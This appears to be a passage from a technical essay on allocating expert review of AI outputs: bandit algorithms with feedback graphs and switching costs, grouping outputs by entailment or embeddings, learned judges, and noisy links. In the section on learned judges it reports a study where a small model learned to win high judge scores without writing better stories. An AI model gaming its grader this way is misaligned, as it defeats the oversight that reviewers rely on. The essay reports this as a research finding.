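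These rates leave out the fees. If we add the fees in the same rough way and assume that one review covers every answer, corrections help most when the fee is low. At a fee of 1, the total is about 18,900 whether or not experts correct the answers. At a fee of 0.25, corrections lower the total from 11,900 to 7,500 and raise the best number of reviews from 15,900 to 20,000.

### Giving harder questions more reviews

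Spreading reviews evenly makes sense when every group is equally hard to judge. Otherwise, groups whose grades vary a lot need more reviews. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) studies how to divide a budget of human labels among many questions when an AI system has already predicted the answers.

The method estimates the average human answer to each question. It starts from the average AI prediction over a large pool of cases and corrects it using the gap between human and AI answers in a labelled sample. It also learns how much weight to give the AI, from none to full. A question's *rectification difficulty* A is the variance that remains in the human answers after this correction. With n labels, the variance of the estimate is A/n.

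If the difficulties were known, the best number of labels for a question would be proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{w A}{c}},$$

where w is the question's importance and c the price of a label. A question with four times the difficulty of another therefore gets twice as many labels. Suppose the office has four groups with an error rate of 2 percent and a fifth with an error rate of 50 percent, and ignores the AI predictions. The standard deviations are 0.14 and 0.5, so the rule gives the fifth group 47 percent of the reviews. An equal split would need 46 percent more reviews for the same total variance.

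Since nobody knows the difficulties in advance, the algorithm of Ye and colleagues estimates them as it collects labels. It starts with three labels for each question, then repeatedly picks the question where one more label should reduce variance the most for its price. To avoid neglecting a question that looked easy by chance, it adds a margin to each estimated difficulty and shrinks that margin as labels accumulate.

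In simulations with 100 questions, the algorithm matched the accuracy of an equal split with 18 to 23 percent fewer labels. On real data, a survey of 68 questions in which GPT-4.1-mini predicted each respondent's answers, it saved only 2.5 to 4.5 percent of the labels compared with equal splits of 2,000 or more. Difficulty varied tenfold between the survey's questions, from 0.024 to 0.239, but the square root in the rule shrinks such differences. The equal split therefore left little room for improvement, as it was only about 10 percent worse than the best possible allocation.

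Below about 1,650 labels, or 24 per question, the equal split was more accurate, mainly because of yes-or-no questions. When most of the answers so far happened to agree, the algorithm treated the question as easy and collected fewer further labels for it while its estimate was still inaccurate. An office with a small budget should therefore start with an equal split and shift towards harder groups only after each group has a few dozen reviews.

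The square-root rule suits an office that wants to report an error rate for every group. If the office instead wants to choose the best answer, the rule can waste reviews on a group whose grades vary widely but which is so clearly worse than the others that further reviews would not change the choice.

Timing can matter as well as difficulty. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, ask when a person should step in during one long AI task, such as writing a literature review. They assume that the AI drifts further from what the person wants with every unreviewed step, and that later reviews take more effort because there is more to read. Under these assumptions, the gaps between reviews should never get shorter, which puts more of the reviews early on. This reasoning does not apply to separate requests, such as individual letters, where an error in one does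 not affect the next.

### When changing the answer has a cost

The algorithms described so far can change their action in every round. Exp3.G draws an action for each request, so if two answers have similar records, it may switch between them thousands of times. *Bandits with Feedback Graphs and Switching Costs* (Arora, Marinov and Mohri, 2019) gives the example of a bank that offers similar credit cards. The response to one card also provides information about related cards, but offering a different card requires a new marketing campaign.

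The standard model adds a charge of 1 to the regret each time the learner changes its action. In a "lazy" version of the textbook algorithm for label-efficient prediction, the learner draws a new action only after a review and otherwise keeps the old one. The regret bound stays the same for losses fixed in advance, and the learner never changes its action more often than it reviews. At worst, the charge therefore amounts to raising the review fee by 1. For an office that grades drafts without changing what it sends, and whose fee was already 1, that raises the total cost by about 26 percent.

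Switching costs increase regret far more under bandit feedback. A learner that sees only the loss of its chosen action must switch between two actions to compare them, and each switch adds a penalty. Its regret therefore rises from order $\sqrt{KT}$ to order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

A simple remedy is to keep each choice for a block of B rounds. That limits the number of changes to T/B, but the learner now makes only T/B decisions, each with up to B times the loss. In a graph with independence number α, the regret from learning grows to about $\sqrt{\alpha T B}$. This regret equals the number of changes when B is $(T/\alpha)^{1/3}$, and each is then $\alpha^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. For scheme A, in which experts judge every answer and α is 5, the best block is about 58 requests long. If a change counts as much as 100 wrong answers, the best length is about 1,260 requests, and the regret is 4.6 times as high.

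Arora and colleagues improved on the bound for equal blocks by replacing α with the domination number γ, the smallest number of actions that together reveal every loss. In a star, where one central action reveals all the others, their algorithm learns only from the centre and never moves directly between two outer actions. It also uses longer blocks when the centre has done well. A star with 1,000 outer actions has an α of 1,000 but a γ of 1, so over a long run the new bound is about a tenth as large.

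### Which graphs escape the higher rate

For years, nobody knew exactly which feedback graphs keep the $\sqrt{T}$ rate when changes have a cost. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues settled the question in their 2026 paper on switching costs, and a version of the proof in the proof checker Lean accompanies it. Up to logarithmic factors, the minimax regret is of order

$$
\begin{cases}
\sqrt{T} & \text{if every pair of actions has a member that reveals the losses of both,}\\
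\gamma^{1/3}\,T^{2/3} & \text{for every other observable graph,}\\
T & \text{if some action is unobservable.}
\end{cases}
$$

The first condition allows the learner to compare any two actions while playing one of them. A separate action that reveals every loss can't replace this condition. Suppose two answers reveal only their own losses and a third reveals all three. If the third is a bad answer, the learner can compare the other two only by switching between them or by sending the bad one. Both add to its regret, which grows as $T^{2/3}$.

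The simplest graph that meets the condition is apple tasting, where passing a request to an expert reveals both losses and sending the answer unread reveals neither. Visits of a fixed length to the revealing action would lead to the $T^{2/3}$ rate. The new algorithm achieves $\sqrt{T}$ by letting the losses decide how long each visit lasts:

1. While sending answers unread, start a probe with a small probability κ before each request.
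2. During a probe, pass requests to the expert and keep a running total of the expert's losses minus the losses that unread answers would have had.
3. Continue while the total is below zero, and go back to unread answers once it reaches zero or more.

If passing a request to the expert always has a loss of 0.4, each unread answer that would have been right adds 0.4 to the total, and each that would have been wrong subtracts 0.6. If the first answer would have been right, the probe ends at once. If the first two would have been wrong and the next three right, the total runs −0.6, −1.2, −0.8, −0.4, 0, and the probe ends after five requests. If unread answers have become permanently worse, the total keeps falling and the office keeps passing requests to the expert.

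A completed probe adds at most 1 to the learner's loss compared with sending the same answers unread, plus the loss from two changes. Starting late also adds to the loss. A probe started at certain moments would never end, because the expert is better from then on. Each such moment that passes without a probe adds at most 1, and on average there are at most 1/κ of these missed moments. With a million requests and κ = 0.001, the office starts at most about 1,000 probes, which add at most about 3,000 to the loss, and the missed moments add at most 1,000 on average.

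The probing rule breaks down with three actions in a cycle, where each reveals its own loss and that of the next. Every pair then contains a small game of apple tasting, but the learner would rest at a different action under each pair's rule. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues replace the strict stopping rule with one under which the learner usually stays where it is and occasionally moves at random. The losses it has just seen make moves to better actions slightly more likely. The learner corrects its loss estimates for these unequal probabilities, and the losses it avoids offset the extra noise in the estimates. The cycle therefore keeps the $\sqrt{T}$ rate although no action reveals all three losses. Removing any one of the three links between different actions raises the rate to $T^{2/3}$.

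### What switching costs do to schemes A and B

Scheme A fails the pair condition, because two answers from different groups do not reveal each other's losses. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the rates for a million requests are:

| Scheme | Rate without switching costs | Rate with switching costs |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme A, each review covers all 40 answers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Scheme A, groups of eight | 2,240 | 17,100 |
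| Scheme A, only the longest answer reveals its group | 5,900 | 17,100 |
| Scheme A, no sharing | 6,300 | 34,200 |
| Scheme B, groups of eight | 17,100 | 17,100 |

Groups of eight now divide scheme A's rate by 2 instead of 2.8. The direction of the links inside a group no longer matters, since five answers are enough to reveal everything in both versions with groups. More importantly, when changes are expensive, scheme A's million reviews no longer give it a better rate than scheme B, so the office has little reason to review everything.

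To restore the $\sqrt{T}$ rate, the office would need at least one link between every pair of answers from different groups. With five groups of eight, that means 640 more links. The office could add them by putting the groups in order and having the expert who reads an answer also score all the answers in later groups. Linking most of the groups is not enough, because a single unlinked pair brings back the $T^{2/3}$ rate in a long run.

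The theorem describes how regret grows but gives little idea of its size. For scheme A with switching costs, the explicit upper bound is about 132,000 and the lower bound is less than 1. For graphs that keep the $\sqrt{T}$ rate, the constant in the upper bound is $2^{40}$, about 1.1 trillion. An office with two choices can use the probing rule, whose costs are small and easy to calculate. With more choices, holding each answer for a block of requests is easier to run and explain, even when the graph allows a better rate in theory.

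## Deciding which outputs may share a verdict

Shared reviews save effort only if the outputs that share them deserve the same verdict. In the forty-answer example, one review counts for eight answers because all eight give the same advice. An office that relies on shared reviews needs a rule for grouping outputs and evidence that the rule works on the office's own material.

### Similar outputs and equal losses

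When the office applies an expert's grade for one output to another, it assumes that both deserve the same loss, or losses that differ by at most a small link error ε. Looking alike is not enough to justify this assumption, because adding the word "not" to a letter barely changes its appearance but can reverse its advice. Two letters can also both be right without having a sentence in common.

*A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) similarly treats two answers as equivalent when a language model with a scoring prompt gives them identical scores. For review, the expert's score replaces the model's. If A scores the same as B and B the same as C, then A scores the same as C. This doesn't hold for outputs that are merely similar, because small differences can add up. Ten small edits can turn a letter into its opposite, and if each edit changes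 the loss by 0.05, the losses of the first and last versions can differ by 0.5. A grouping rule therefore has to hold for every pair in a group, not just for neighbours.

Qi and colleagues link actions whose averages are close, which is a weaker basis for sharing a verdict than equal verdicts. Suppose two kinds of answer are each wrong for 10 percent of requests, but never for the same ones. Their averages are identical, yet their verdicts differ on 20 percent of requests. An office can accept this if it only wants to know which kind is better in the long run, because the errors cancel out, but not if it uses the review to approve individual letters.

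Linking actions whose averages are within ε of each other also limits the shape of the graph. If three outer actions are all linked to a central one, at least two of them have averages on the same side of the central average, and so within ε of each other. Those two must be linked, so the graph cannot contain a star with three or more unlinked outer actions. Qi and colleagues prove that the independence number of such a graph is at most twice its domination number, which rules out the large gaps between the two numbers found in stars.

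### Identical and equivalent outputs

The strongest reason to link two outputs is that they are identical. A program can find these matches by comparing texts, ignoring trivial differences such as capital letters. This saves less work when answers vary more. For *Powergrading*, Basu, Jacobs and Vanderwende (2013) collected 698 answers to each of ten questions from the United States citizenship test. People gave 57 different answers when asked what the first ten amendments to the Constitution are called, and 586 when asked what the Declaration of Independence did. The average was about 250 per question, so exact matching would cut the reading by nearly two thirds overall, but by only a sixth for the question with the most varied answers.

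Identical texts can deserve different verdicts if they answer different requests. "You have 30 days to appeal" may be right for one claimant and wrong for another whose case falls under a different rule. Two outputs can share a verdict only if their requests also match on every fact that affects it.

Experts may also grade the same text differently on different days. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, used a strong language model in place of a human expert. Its repeated grades for the same piece of work had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100, so two grades typically differed by about 6 points. Borrowed grades can't be more consistent than the original grades, however the outputs are grouped.

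Outputs that are written differently can be equivalent, mainly in computer code and mathematics. For some pairs of programs, such as two versions that differ only in a variable's name or the arrangement of a loop, a tool can prove that both give the same results for every input. An expert's verdict on the results of one then holds for the other. A verdict on speed or readability does not carry over, because the proof covers only the results.

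Testing is weaker than proof because it covers only some inputs. Suppose a program decides whether an appeal is in time. One version accepts appeals filed after fewer than 30 days, and another accepts those filed after at most 30. Their code differs by one character, and they disagree only on day 30. If each test picks a delay at random from 365 possible days, 100 tests have a 76 percent chance of missing the difference. A test of day 30 would find it. Many claimants file on the last day, so the programs may disagree on a far larger share of real cases than of random tests.

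### Answers that entail each other

Entailment is the closest substitute for a proof when the outputs are ordinary prose. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two texts that entail each other have the same meaning, and language models trained for the task can estimate whether one text entails another.

Researchers use this test to compute *semantic entropy*, a measure of how uncertain a language model is. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the procedure. A program samples several answers to one question, compares them in pairs and puts answers that entail each other into the same group. If $p_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$, the entropy is

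$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

Ten answers that split by meaning into groups of six, three and one have an entropy of about 0.90, and ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0. A review scheme can use the groups without computing the entropy. An expert would read one answer from each group instead of all ten.

Entailment suits short factual answers. It groups "Paris" with "It's Paris" as answers to the same question, and it separates "30 days" from "90 days" because the first doesn't entail the second. Its main weakness is separating answers that belong together. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested it on 1,000 pairs of correct answers with very different lengths. The average score was only 0.29 on a scale where 1 means full equivalence, and 0.27 for pairs that matched a full sentence with the bare answer.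 In an example from *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024), two correct descriptions of mammals fail the test because one adds "like humans and dogs".

Splitting a good group wastes reviews, but that is safer than merging two groups that differ, which produces wrong verdicts. In these tests, entailment failed by splitting good groups. The tests don't measure how often it merges answers that an expert would grade differently.

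When one answer entails another but not the reverse, the two can share only some verdicts. The office's full answer entails the short one because it contains the same ruling. If the full answer is true, so is the short one, and if the short one is false, so is the full one. But if the full answer is false, the short one may still be true, since the mistake may be in the exceptions. What the office learns about one answer from grading the other therefore depends on the verdict, and a fixed feedback graph cannot represent that dependence. These inferences also apply only to truth, so an expert who marks the short answer down for leaving out the exceptions has to grade it separately.

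Answers can be grouped correctly even if they are all wrong. If seven answers name the same wrong city, one review is enough to reject them all. The size of a group is not evidence that its answers are correct, so an office that approved large groups without reading them would let through the mistakes its AI system makes most consistently.

A small sample also tends to miss some groups, so an office that counts only those it has seen will budget for too few reviews. McCabe and colleagues borrow a correction from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have not yet seen. With n answers in k groups, of which f groups contain a single answer, the estimated number of groups is

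$$\frac{k\,n}{n-f}.$$

If ten answers fall into four groups, and two of those groups contain only one answer each, the estimated total is five groups, so the office should expect one more group. McCabe and colleagues used a refined version of this rule to correct entropy estimates from ten answers, and checked the results against estimates from 100 answers. The correction reduced the error for all five language models on all four sets of questions. On one set of biomedical questions, it cut the mean squared error for one model from 1.79 to 0.69.

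### Closeness of embeddings

Comparing every pair of outputs soon takes a lot of work, since 1,000 outputs form 499,500 pairs. An embedding model reduces this work because it processes each text only once. It turns the text into a list of numbers that specifies a direction in a space with many dimensions. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The office can then link all pairs whose similarity is above some threshold.

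Embeddings work well for sorting texts by topic but are much worse at detecting the one detail that determines whether a text is correct. Hoche and colleagues took correct answers and changed only the key fact, such as the name of a capital city. The average similarity between the original and the altered answer was 0.91. A threshold high enough to separate such pairs would also separate many harmless rewordings.

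This figure does not show how often two outputs with a similarity of 0.91 deserve different verdicts, because the researchers built the pairs to contradict each other. Measuring that requires naturally occurring texts that experts have graded. *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions* (Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer, 2026) uses 992 solutions from a university thermodynamics exam. A language model transcribed the handwriting in five formats, and nine embedding models embedded the transcriptions. Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer then checked whether human graders had given similar solutions similar scores.

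The relationship was weak, with a rank correlation of 0.198 for the best combination of format and model, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Even the most similar pairs differed in score almost as much as random pairs. The best clustering, which the researchers chose after seeing the scores, divided the roughly 250 solutions to each problem into 47 clusters on average. About 73 percent of the solutions were in clusters of at least five, and scores within those clusters still spanned about 7 points. An office that grouped outputs this way would have many groups to review, and its shared verdicts would be unreliable.

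A small experiment in the same paper suggests why. Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer wrote five correct statements about the work done by a Carnot engine, an idealised heat engine. They made three near-copies of each statement, each with a physics error, such as using Celsius instead of absolute temperatures. The embeddings placed each correct statement next to its flawed copies rather than the other correct statements.

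These were students' exam solutions, which have many steps and so leave more room for small errors than a short letter does. The result still shows that an embedding model's similarity scores can bear little relation to an expert's judgment of similarity.

Training can bring the two closer together. Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder on sets of three answers to the same question, two correct and one incorrect. They adjusted the encoder until the two correct answers were more similar to each other than to the incorrect one by at least 0.2. The encoder also takes the question as input, which helps it focus on the part of the answer that matters.

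Replacing the usual comparison with this encoder improved methods for detecting wrong answers in 120 of 126 tests. The best method gave a wrong answer a higher uncertainty score than a right one 76 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for the strongest existing method. This is only indirect evidence for sharing verdicts, because the study measured how well the methods detect errors, not how often grouped answers deserve the same grade. But an office with a record of past reviews already has the kind of data needed to train such an encoder, namely passing and failing answers to the same question.

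### Grading clusters instead of single answers

Teachers tried sharing verdicts before AI developers did. In *Powergrading*, a teacher can mark a whole cluster of similar answers as right or wrong and then correct the exceptions. Basu and colleagues trained a program to estimate whether two answers belong together, using features such as shared words, spelling and length. For each question, the program then sorted 698 answers into 10 clusters with 5 subclusters each. If the teacher had an answer key, the program used it to mark the clusters in advance.

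After this automatic marking and three actions by the teacher, an average of about 30 more actions were needed to make every grade right. Without an answer key, about 37 were needed. Grading each answer separately would have taken 698 actions. The number remaining varied widely between questions. The question on naming the first ten amendments left one or two actions, while the one about the Declaration of Independence left between 80 and 145, depending on the grader.

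These figures overstate how much work a review scheme could save. Basu and colleagues simulated a teacher who always picks the most useful next action, which requires knowing which answers have the wrong grade. A real teacher would have to read the answers to know that. Each remaining action corrects at least one answer, so the clusters left at least 4 percent of answers with the wrong grade after the first three actions. An office that copied verdicts within the clusters and never checked them would keep those errors.

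Some of the errors came from small differences in wording. One question asks who becomes president if neither the president nor the vice-president can serve. The right answer is the speaker of the House, but the program also accepted "speaker of the senate". In other cases it rejected correct answers, such as "become our own country" as a description of independence.

The graders sometimes disagreed. Of the 698 answers about the Declaration of Independence, two graders each marked 587 correct and the third marked 492, so the third disagreed with each of the others on at least 95 answers, or about 14 percent. No clustering could satisfy all three graders on a question like that.

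More recent systems use clusters to choose which answers an expert should grade, and have a language model grade the rest. *SteLLA* (2025) groups students' answers by their embeddings and picks the answer at the centre of each cluster. These central answers become examples in the prompt for a language model, which then grades each answer separately, so a cluster that mixes right and wrong answers does less harm.

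*Language Models are Few-Shot Graders* (2025) also gives a language model graded examples and finds that the examples make its grades more accurate. Examples retrieved for the answer being graded help more than random ones. An expert's grade can thus influence the verdict on a similar answer without determining it.

### Learned judges as graded links

A learned judge, often called a reward model, takes this idea further. Developers train it on outputs that experts have graded, and it predicts grades for the rest. Each expert grade affects many predictions, some strongly and others hardly at all. In effect, every reviewed output is linked to every other output, and the strength of each link depends on how similar the judge's internal representations of the two outputs are.

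A simple judge shows how this works. Suppose it represents each output x by an embedding φ(x) of length 1 and predicts a loss by multiplying the embedding by a list of weights. An expert reviews x and assigns a loss of $\ell(x)$, while the judge predicted $\hat\ell(x)$. A small training step of size η then changes the prediction for another output y by

$$\eta\,\bigl(\ell(x)-\hat\ell(x)\bigr)\,\varphi(x)\cdot\varphi(y).$$

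The last factor is the cosine similarity of x and y. For the pairs with one altered fact, it is 0.91, so y receives 91 percent of the correction that x receives, even if y should get the opposite verdict. The judge can learn to tell the two apart only if experts grade enough such pairs. Larger judges also adjust their embeddings during training, which can make the important differences easier to detect.

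Graded links also affect which outputs an expert should review. Wei and colleagues assume that the quality of a model's reply depends linearly on the features of the prompt, so a grade for one prompt carries information about others. Their program requests a grade for the past prompt whose features are least covered by earlier reviews. A simpler version that requests grades only for the current prompt can fail badly. If the graded prompts have nothing in common with the rest, their grades provide no information about the rest, and regret grows in proportion to T.

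Ye and Benton tested how far a few expert grades can go. They trained one small language model to write short stories and another to plan experiments in AI safety research. These tasks have no answer key, so experts have to judge quality. A stronger language model acted as the expert, and the judge was a copy of the small model. They first measured how much each small model improved when the expert graded every output, which took around 100,000 grades. They then tried to achieve the same improvement with fewer grades.

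| Source of the judge's grades | Stories: share of the improvement | Research plans: share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Judge with expert guidance in its instructions | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert grades | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Judge trained on expert feedback | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

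For the stories, the full improvement required a third of the original number of grades. The expert's written comments mattered as well as its scores. A judge that learned from scores alone stopped being useful within 200 training steps of each update, because the small model had learned to get high scores from the judge without writing better stories.

The judge also agreed less with the expert as the small model changed, so the researchers had to collect new expert feedback periodically. In a review scheme, links can therefore weaken over time even if the judge stays the same. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and their expert was a language model, whose judgements may be easier to imitate than a person's.

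When they put expert feedback into the judge's instructions, choosing outputs for review where the judge was unsure, or where it disagreed with the expert, worked no better than choosing them at random.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, had more success with choosing informative examples. They trained a language model on choices between two responses, using a judge that also estimates its own uncertainty. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the model performed as well as one trained on 200,000 by a standard method. The choices came from a larger AI model trained on human feedback, not from people.

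The tenfold saving comes largely from updating the model and the judge continuously and from asking about more informative pairs. It does not measure the value of having a learned judge, because both methods used one. Other results in the same paper support using a judge. When Asghari and colleagues trained the language model directly on the choices as they came in, the model did worse than when they used a judge.

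### Testing groups with random pairs

No published study appears to have run a feedback-graph algorithm on expert review of language-model outputs. Wei and colleagues come close, but their program doesn't use a feedback graph. The evidence on similarity comes mostly from exam answers and short factual questions. An office therefore has to measure for itself how often outputs in the same group deserve different verdicts.

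It can do so with a simple test:

1. Fix the grouping rule and decide what counts as a disagreement, for example two grades more than 0.1 apart.
2. Pick an output at random, then a second one at random from the same group. Repeat this until there are enough pairs, using each output only once.
3. Mix the outputs into the experts' normal queue, so that nobody knows which ones form a pair or what grade the other received.
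4. Count the pairs that disagree.

In the forty-answer example, a pair consists of one request and two kinds of answer from the same group. Both answers must respond to that request because the link concerns their losses in the same round.

If a fraction p of all possible pairs disagree, the chance of seeing no disagreement in 300 random pairs is $(1-p)^{300}$. This is 5 percent when p is 0.99 percent. An office that finds no disagreement can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 1 percent. As a rule of thumb, the limit is 3 divided by the number of pairs. A few disagreements raise it quickly:

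| Disagreements in 300 pairs | Observed rate | Upper limit with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 5.6% |

The test takes 600 reviews. With a fee of 1 per review, the best budget for scheme B was about 10,800 reviews over a million requests, so the test would use less than 6 percent of that budget.

A low average disagreement rate can hide a group with a high one. If one of five equally large groups has a disagreement rate of 5 percent and the others have none, the overall rate is only 1 percent. With 300 pairs spread evenly, each group gets 60, and finding no disagreement in 60 pairs shows only that the group's rate is below about 5 percent. To show that a particular group's rate is below 1 percent, the office needs about 300 pairs from it. To be 95 percent confident about all five groups at once, it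 needs about 460 from each.

To help interpret the result, the office can send some outputs to two experts and measure how often they disagree about the same text. If the experts disagree 2 percent of the time, even perfect groups have only a 0.2 percent chance of passing 300 pairs without a disagreement. The office can also test pairs from different groups. If 98 percent of all outputs are right, two random outputs get different verdicts only 3.9 percent of the time, so a similar rate within groups would mean that the grouping adds nothing.

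The disagreement rate is also the error rate from copying verdicts. Suppose 10 percent of the outputs in a large group are wrong. The correct verdicts for two random members then differ with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18 percent, so a verdict copied from one to the other is wrong 18 percent of the time. Reviewing three members and applying the majority verdict lowers the error rate to about 12 percent, and more reviews can bring it down to 10 percent. The office has to split the group to get below that, because any single verdict for the whole group is wrong for at least one output in ten.

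The disagreeing pairs often show where to split the group. If the outputs in most of these pairs give different deadlines, the office can divide the group by deadline. It should then test the new groups on fresh pairs, because a split designed around known disagreements will look better on those pairs than on others. The reviewed pairs can also improve the grouping program itself. *Semi-Supervised Clustering for Short Answer Scoring* uses part of the graders' effort before and during clustering, for example to specify which answers belong together. This raised agreement with human scores from 0.504 to 0.566 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

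If the grades are numbers, the office should also record which output in each pair did worse and by how much. This can reveal a consistent bias towards one kind of answer, even if each difference is too small to count as a disagreement.

A learned judge has no groups to test, so the office compares the judge's predictions with blind expert grades for a random sample of outputs. Ye and Benton needed around 1,000 graded outputs to measure this agreement reliably. With either method, the office should repeat the test whenever the AI system or the rules it applies change, because the old sample is weak evidence about the new outputs.

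## When links are noisy, wrong or unknown

Even links that pass a test with random pairs are rarely perfect. A borrowed verdict may be off by a random amount, or off in the same direction every time. Random errors average out and only slow the learner down, but a consistent error can add to the regret in every round. Sometimes no verdict arrives, and sometimes the office does not know which actions would have revealed it.

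### Noisy links

Suppose an expert reads one answer closely and gives the other seven in its group a quick score. The quick scores are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but right on average. Kocák and colleagues model such cases by giving each link a weight between 0 and 1. Their example is the operator of a solar panel, who measures the power at the current angle exactly and gets rougher readings for other angles from sensors. If the link from action i to action j has weight w, choosing i reveals

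$$c = w\,\ell(j) + (1-w)\,\xi,$$

where ξ is a random error that averages zero and stays within fixed limits. A weight of 1 reveals the true loss, and a weight of 0 reveals nothing but noise. The learner always sees its own loss exactly, and it learns the weights after choosing.

A loss of 0.6 appears as 0.3 on average through a link of weight 0.5. Dividing by the weight corrects this but also enlarges the noise. The remaining error is ξ at a weight of 0.5 and 9ξ at a weight of 0.1. Averaging shrinks this error. If one corrected observation is typically off by 0.5, the average of 100 is off by about 0.05 and the average of 10,000 by about 0.005. A noisy link therefore leaves no permanent error, but as a rough rule, a link of weight $w$ needs $1/w^2$ times as many observations as an exact one.

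The learner has to decide which links are good enough to use. Using more of them lowers the independence number, but the weakest ones need many more observations. The *effective independence number* is the best compromise:

$$\alpha^* = \min_{w} \frac{\alpha(w)}{w^2},$$

where α(w) is the independence number of the graph after removing every link with a weight below w. Suppose that under scheme A, where experts judge every answer, links within a group have a weight of 0.8 and links between groups a weight of 0.3. The options over a million requests are, without constants and logarithms:

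| Links in use | α(w) | α(w)/w² | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own losses only | 40 | 40 | 6,300 |
| Links within groups | 5 | 7.8 | 2,800 |
| All links | 1 | 11.1 | 3,300 |

Here α* is 7.8, so the noise raises the rate from 2,240 to 2,800. If links exist only within groups, they stop improving the rate once their weight falls below about 0.35, because 5/w² then exceeds 40.

Finding the best cutoff directly would require many independence numbers, each of which can be hard to compute. Kocák and colleagues avoid this with Exp3-WIX, a version of Exp3-IX that uses every observation but scales it by the weight of its link. Suppose the learner sends answer 1 with probability 0.2 and answer 2 with probability 0.8. Sending answer 1 reveals its own loss with weight 1, and sending answer 2 reveals answer 1's loss with weight 0.5. The algorithm adds up each probability times its squared weight,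 which gives 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. It then multiplies each observation by its weight and divides by 0.4. If answer 1's loss is 0.6, the estimate is 1.5 when the learner sends answer 1 and 0.375 on average when it sends answer 2. The overall average is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.6, which matches the true loss.

Exp3-WIX has regret of order $\sqrt{\alpha^* T}$, up to logarithmic factors, and the user doesn't need to know α* or T. Since α* is never more than K, noisy links cannot make the guarantee much worse than that of a bandit learner. If every weight is at least 0.5, α* is at most 4, however many actions there are. When all weights, including those on self-loops, are either zero or one fixed value, no algorithm can do substantially better. It is not known whether α* gives the best possible rate for every set of weights.

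In a simulation with 25 actions on a grid and 5,000 rounds, Exp3-WIX performed consistently well. Methods with a fixed cutoff did well only at moderate cutoffs, which the formula for α* would not have picked, and a bandit algorithm that ignored the links did much worse. One cutoff method treated every link it kept as exact and also did well, despite its biased estimates. However, the simulation used a single table of slowly changing losses.

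Errors in right-or-wrong verdicts don't usually average zero. Suppose copying a verdict reverses it 10 percent of the time. An answer that is wrong on 10 percent of requests will then appear wrong on 18 percent, with 9 points from wrong answers copied correctly and 9 from right answers marked wrong. If the office knows the reversal rate, it can recover the true figure by subtracting 0.1 from the apparent rate and dividing by 0.8. If it doesn't, and the rate differs between answers, the ranking can change. An answer that is wrong on 12 percent of requests, with only 2 percent of its verdicts reversed, will appear wrong on 13.5 percent. It will rank above the first answer even though it is wrong more often, and collecting more copied verdicts will only make that ranking look more certain.

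### Links with a consistent error

The model of Castiglioni and colleagues allows for errors that do not average out. Inferred losses may be off by up to ε, the link error. All links run both ways, and for each link the learner has a formula that estimates the neighbouring action's result from the result of the chosen action.

Their algorithm is a confidence-bound method. Written for losses, each round has three steps:

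1. For each action, average its own observed losses and those inferred from its neighbours.
2. Subtract a margin for chance, which shrinks as observations accumulate, and then subtract ε, which never shrinks.
3. Choose the action with the lowest result.

The chance margins and the link error account for the two terms of the regret bound, $\sqrt{\alpha T}$ and εT. With an ε of 0.01 and a million requests, that is about 10,000, more than four times scheme A's whole rate of 2,240 with exact links. It is also more than the 6,300 that the office would face if it ignored the links. The table gives the totals for other link errors, again without constants and logarithms:

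| Link error ε | Extra regret εT | Scheme A's rate with links | Links improve the rate up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 3,240 | 17 million requests |
| 0.004 | 4,000 | 6,240 | 1 million requests |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 12,240 | 170,000 requests |
| 0.05 | 50,000 | 52,240 | 6,700 requests |

For right-or-wrong verdicts, the average losses of two answers can't differ by more than the rate at which their verdicts disagree. An office that finds no disagreement in 300 random pairs can therefore take ε to be below about 0.01. That doesn't justify sharing for a million requests under scheme A. Showing that ε is below 0.004 would take about 750 pairs without a disagreement. The true link error may be much smaller than the disagreement rate, though, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out.

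Scheme B, in which the office sends answers unread or pays for a review, can tolerate larger errors because its rate without sharing is so high. Castiglioni and colleagues' theorem requires self-loops, so it doesn't cover scheme B, but adding εT to the scheme's rates gives a rough estimate of the errors' effect. Sharing lowers the rate from 34,200 to 17,100 over a million requests, so it should help as long as ε is below about 0.017.

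When the learner never observes an answer's loss directly, no algorithm can remove the linear term. Suppose experts review only answer 1, which has an average loss of 0.30, and the office infers that answer 2 has the same average, give or take 0.01. The true average of answer 2 could be 0.29 or 0.31, and the learner can't find out which from more reviews of answer 1. As with an unobservable action, the learner cannot do well in both cases, and its regret is at least 0.005T in one of them, or 5,000 over a million requests.

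When the office sees each answer's own loss, it can use borrowed verdicts early and direct ones later. If borrowing shifts each answer's average loss by at most 0.01, an answer that looks more than 0.02 worse than another, after allowing for chance, really is worse. The office can drop it and compare the remaining answers using only their direct verdicts.

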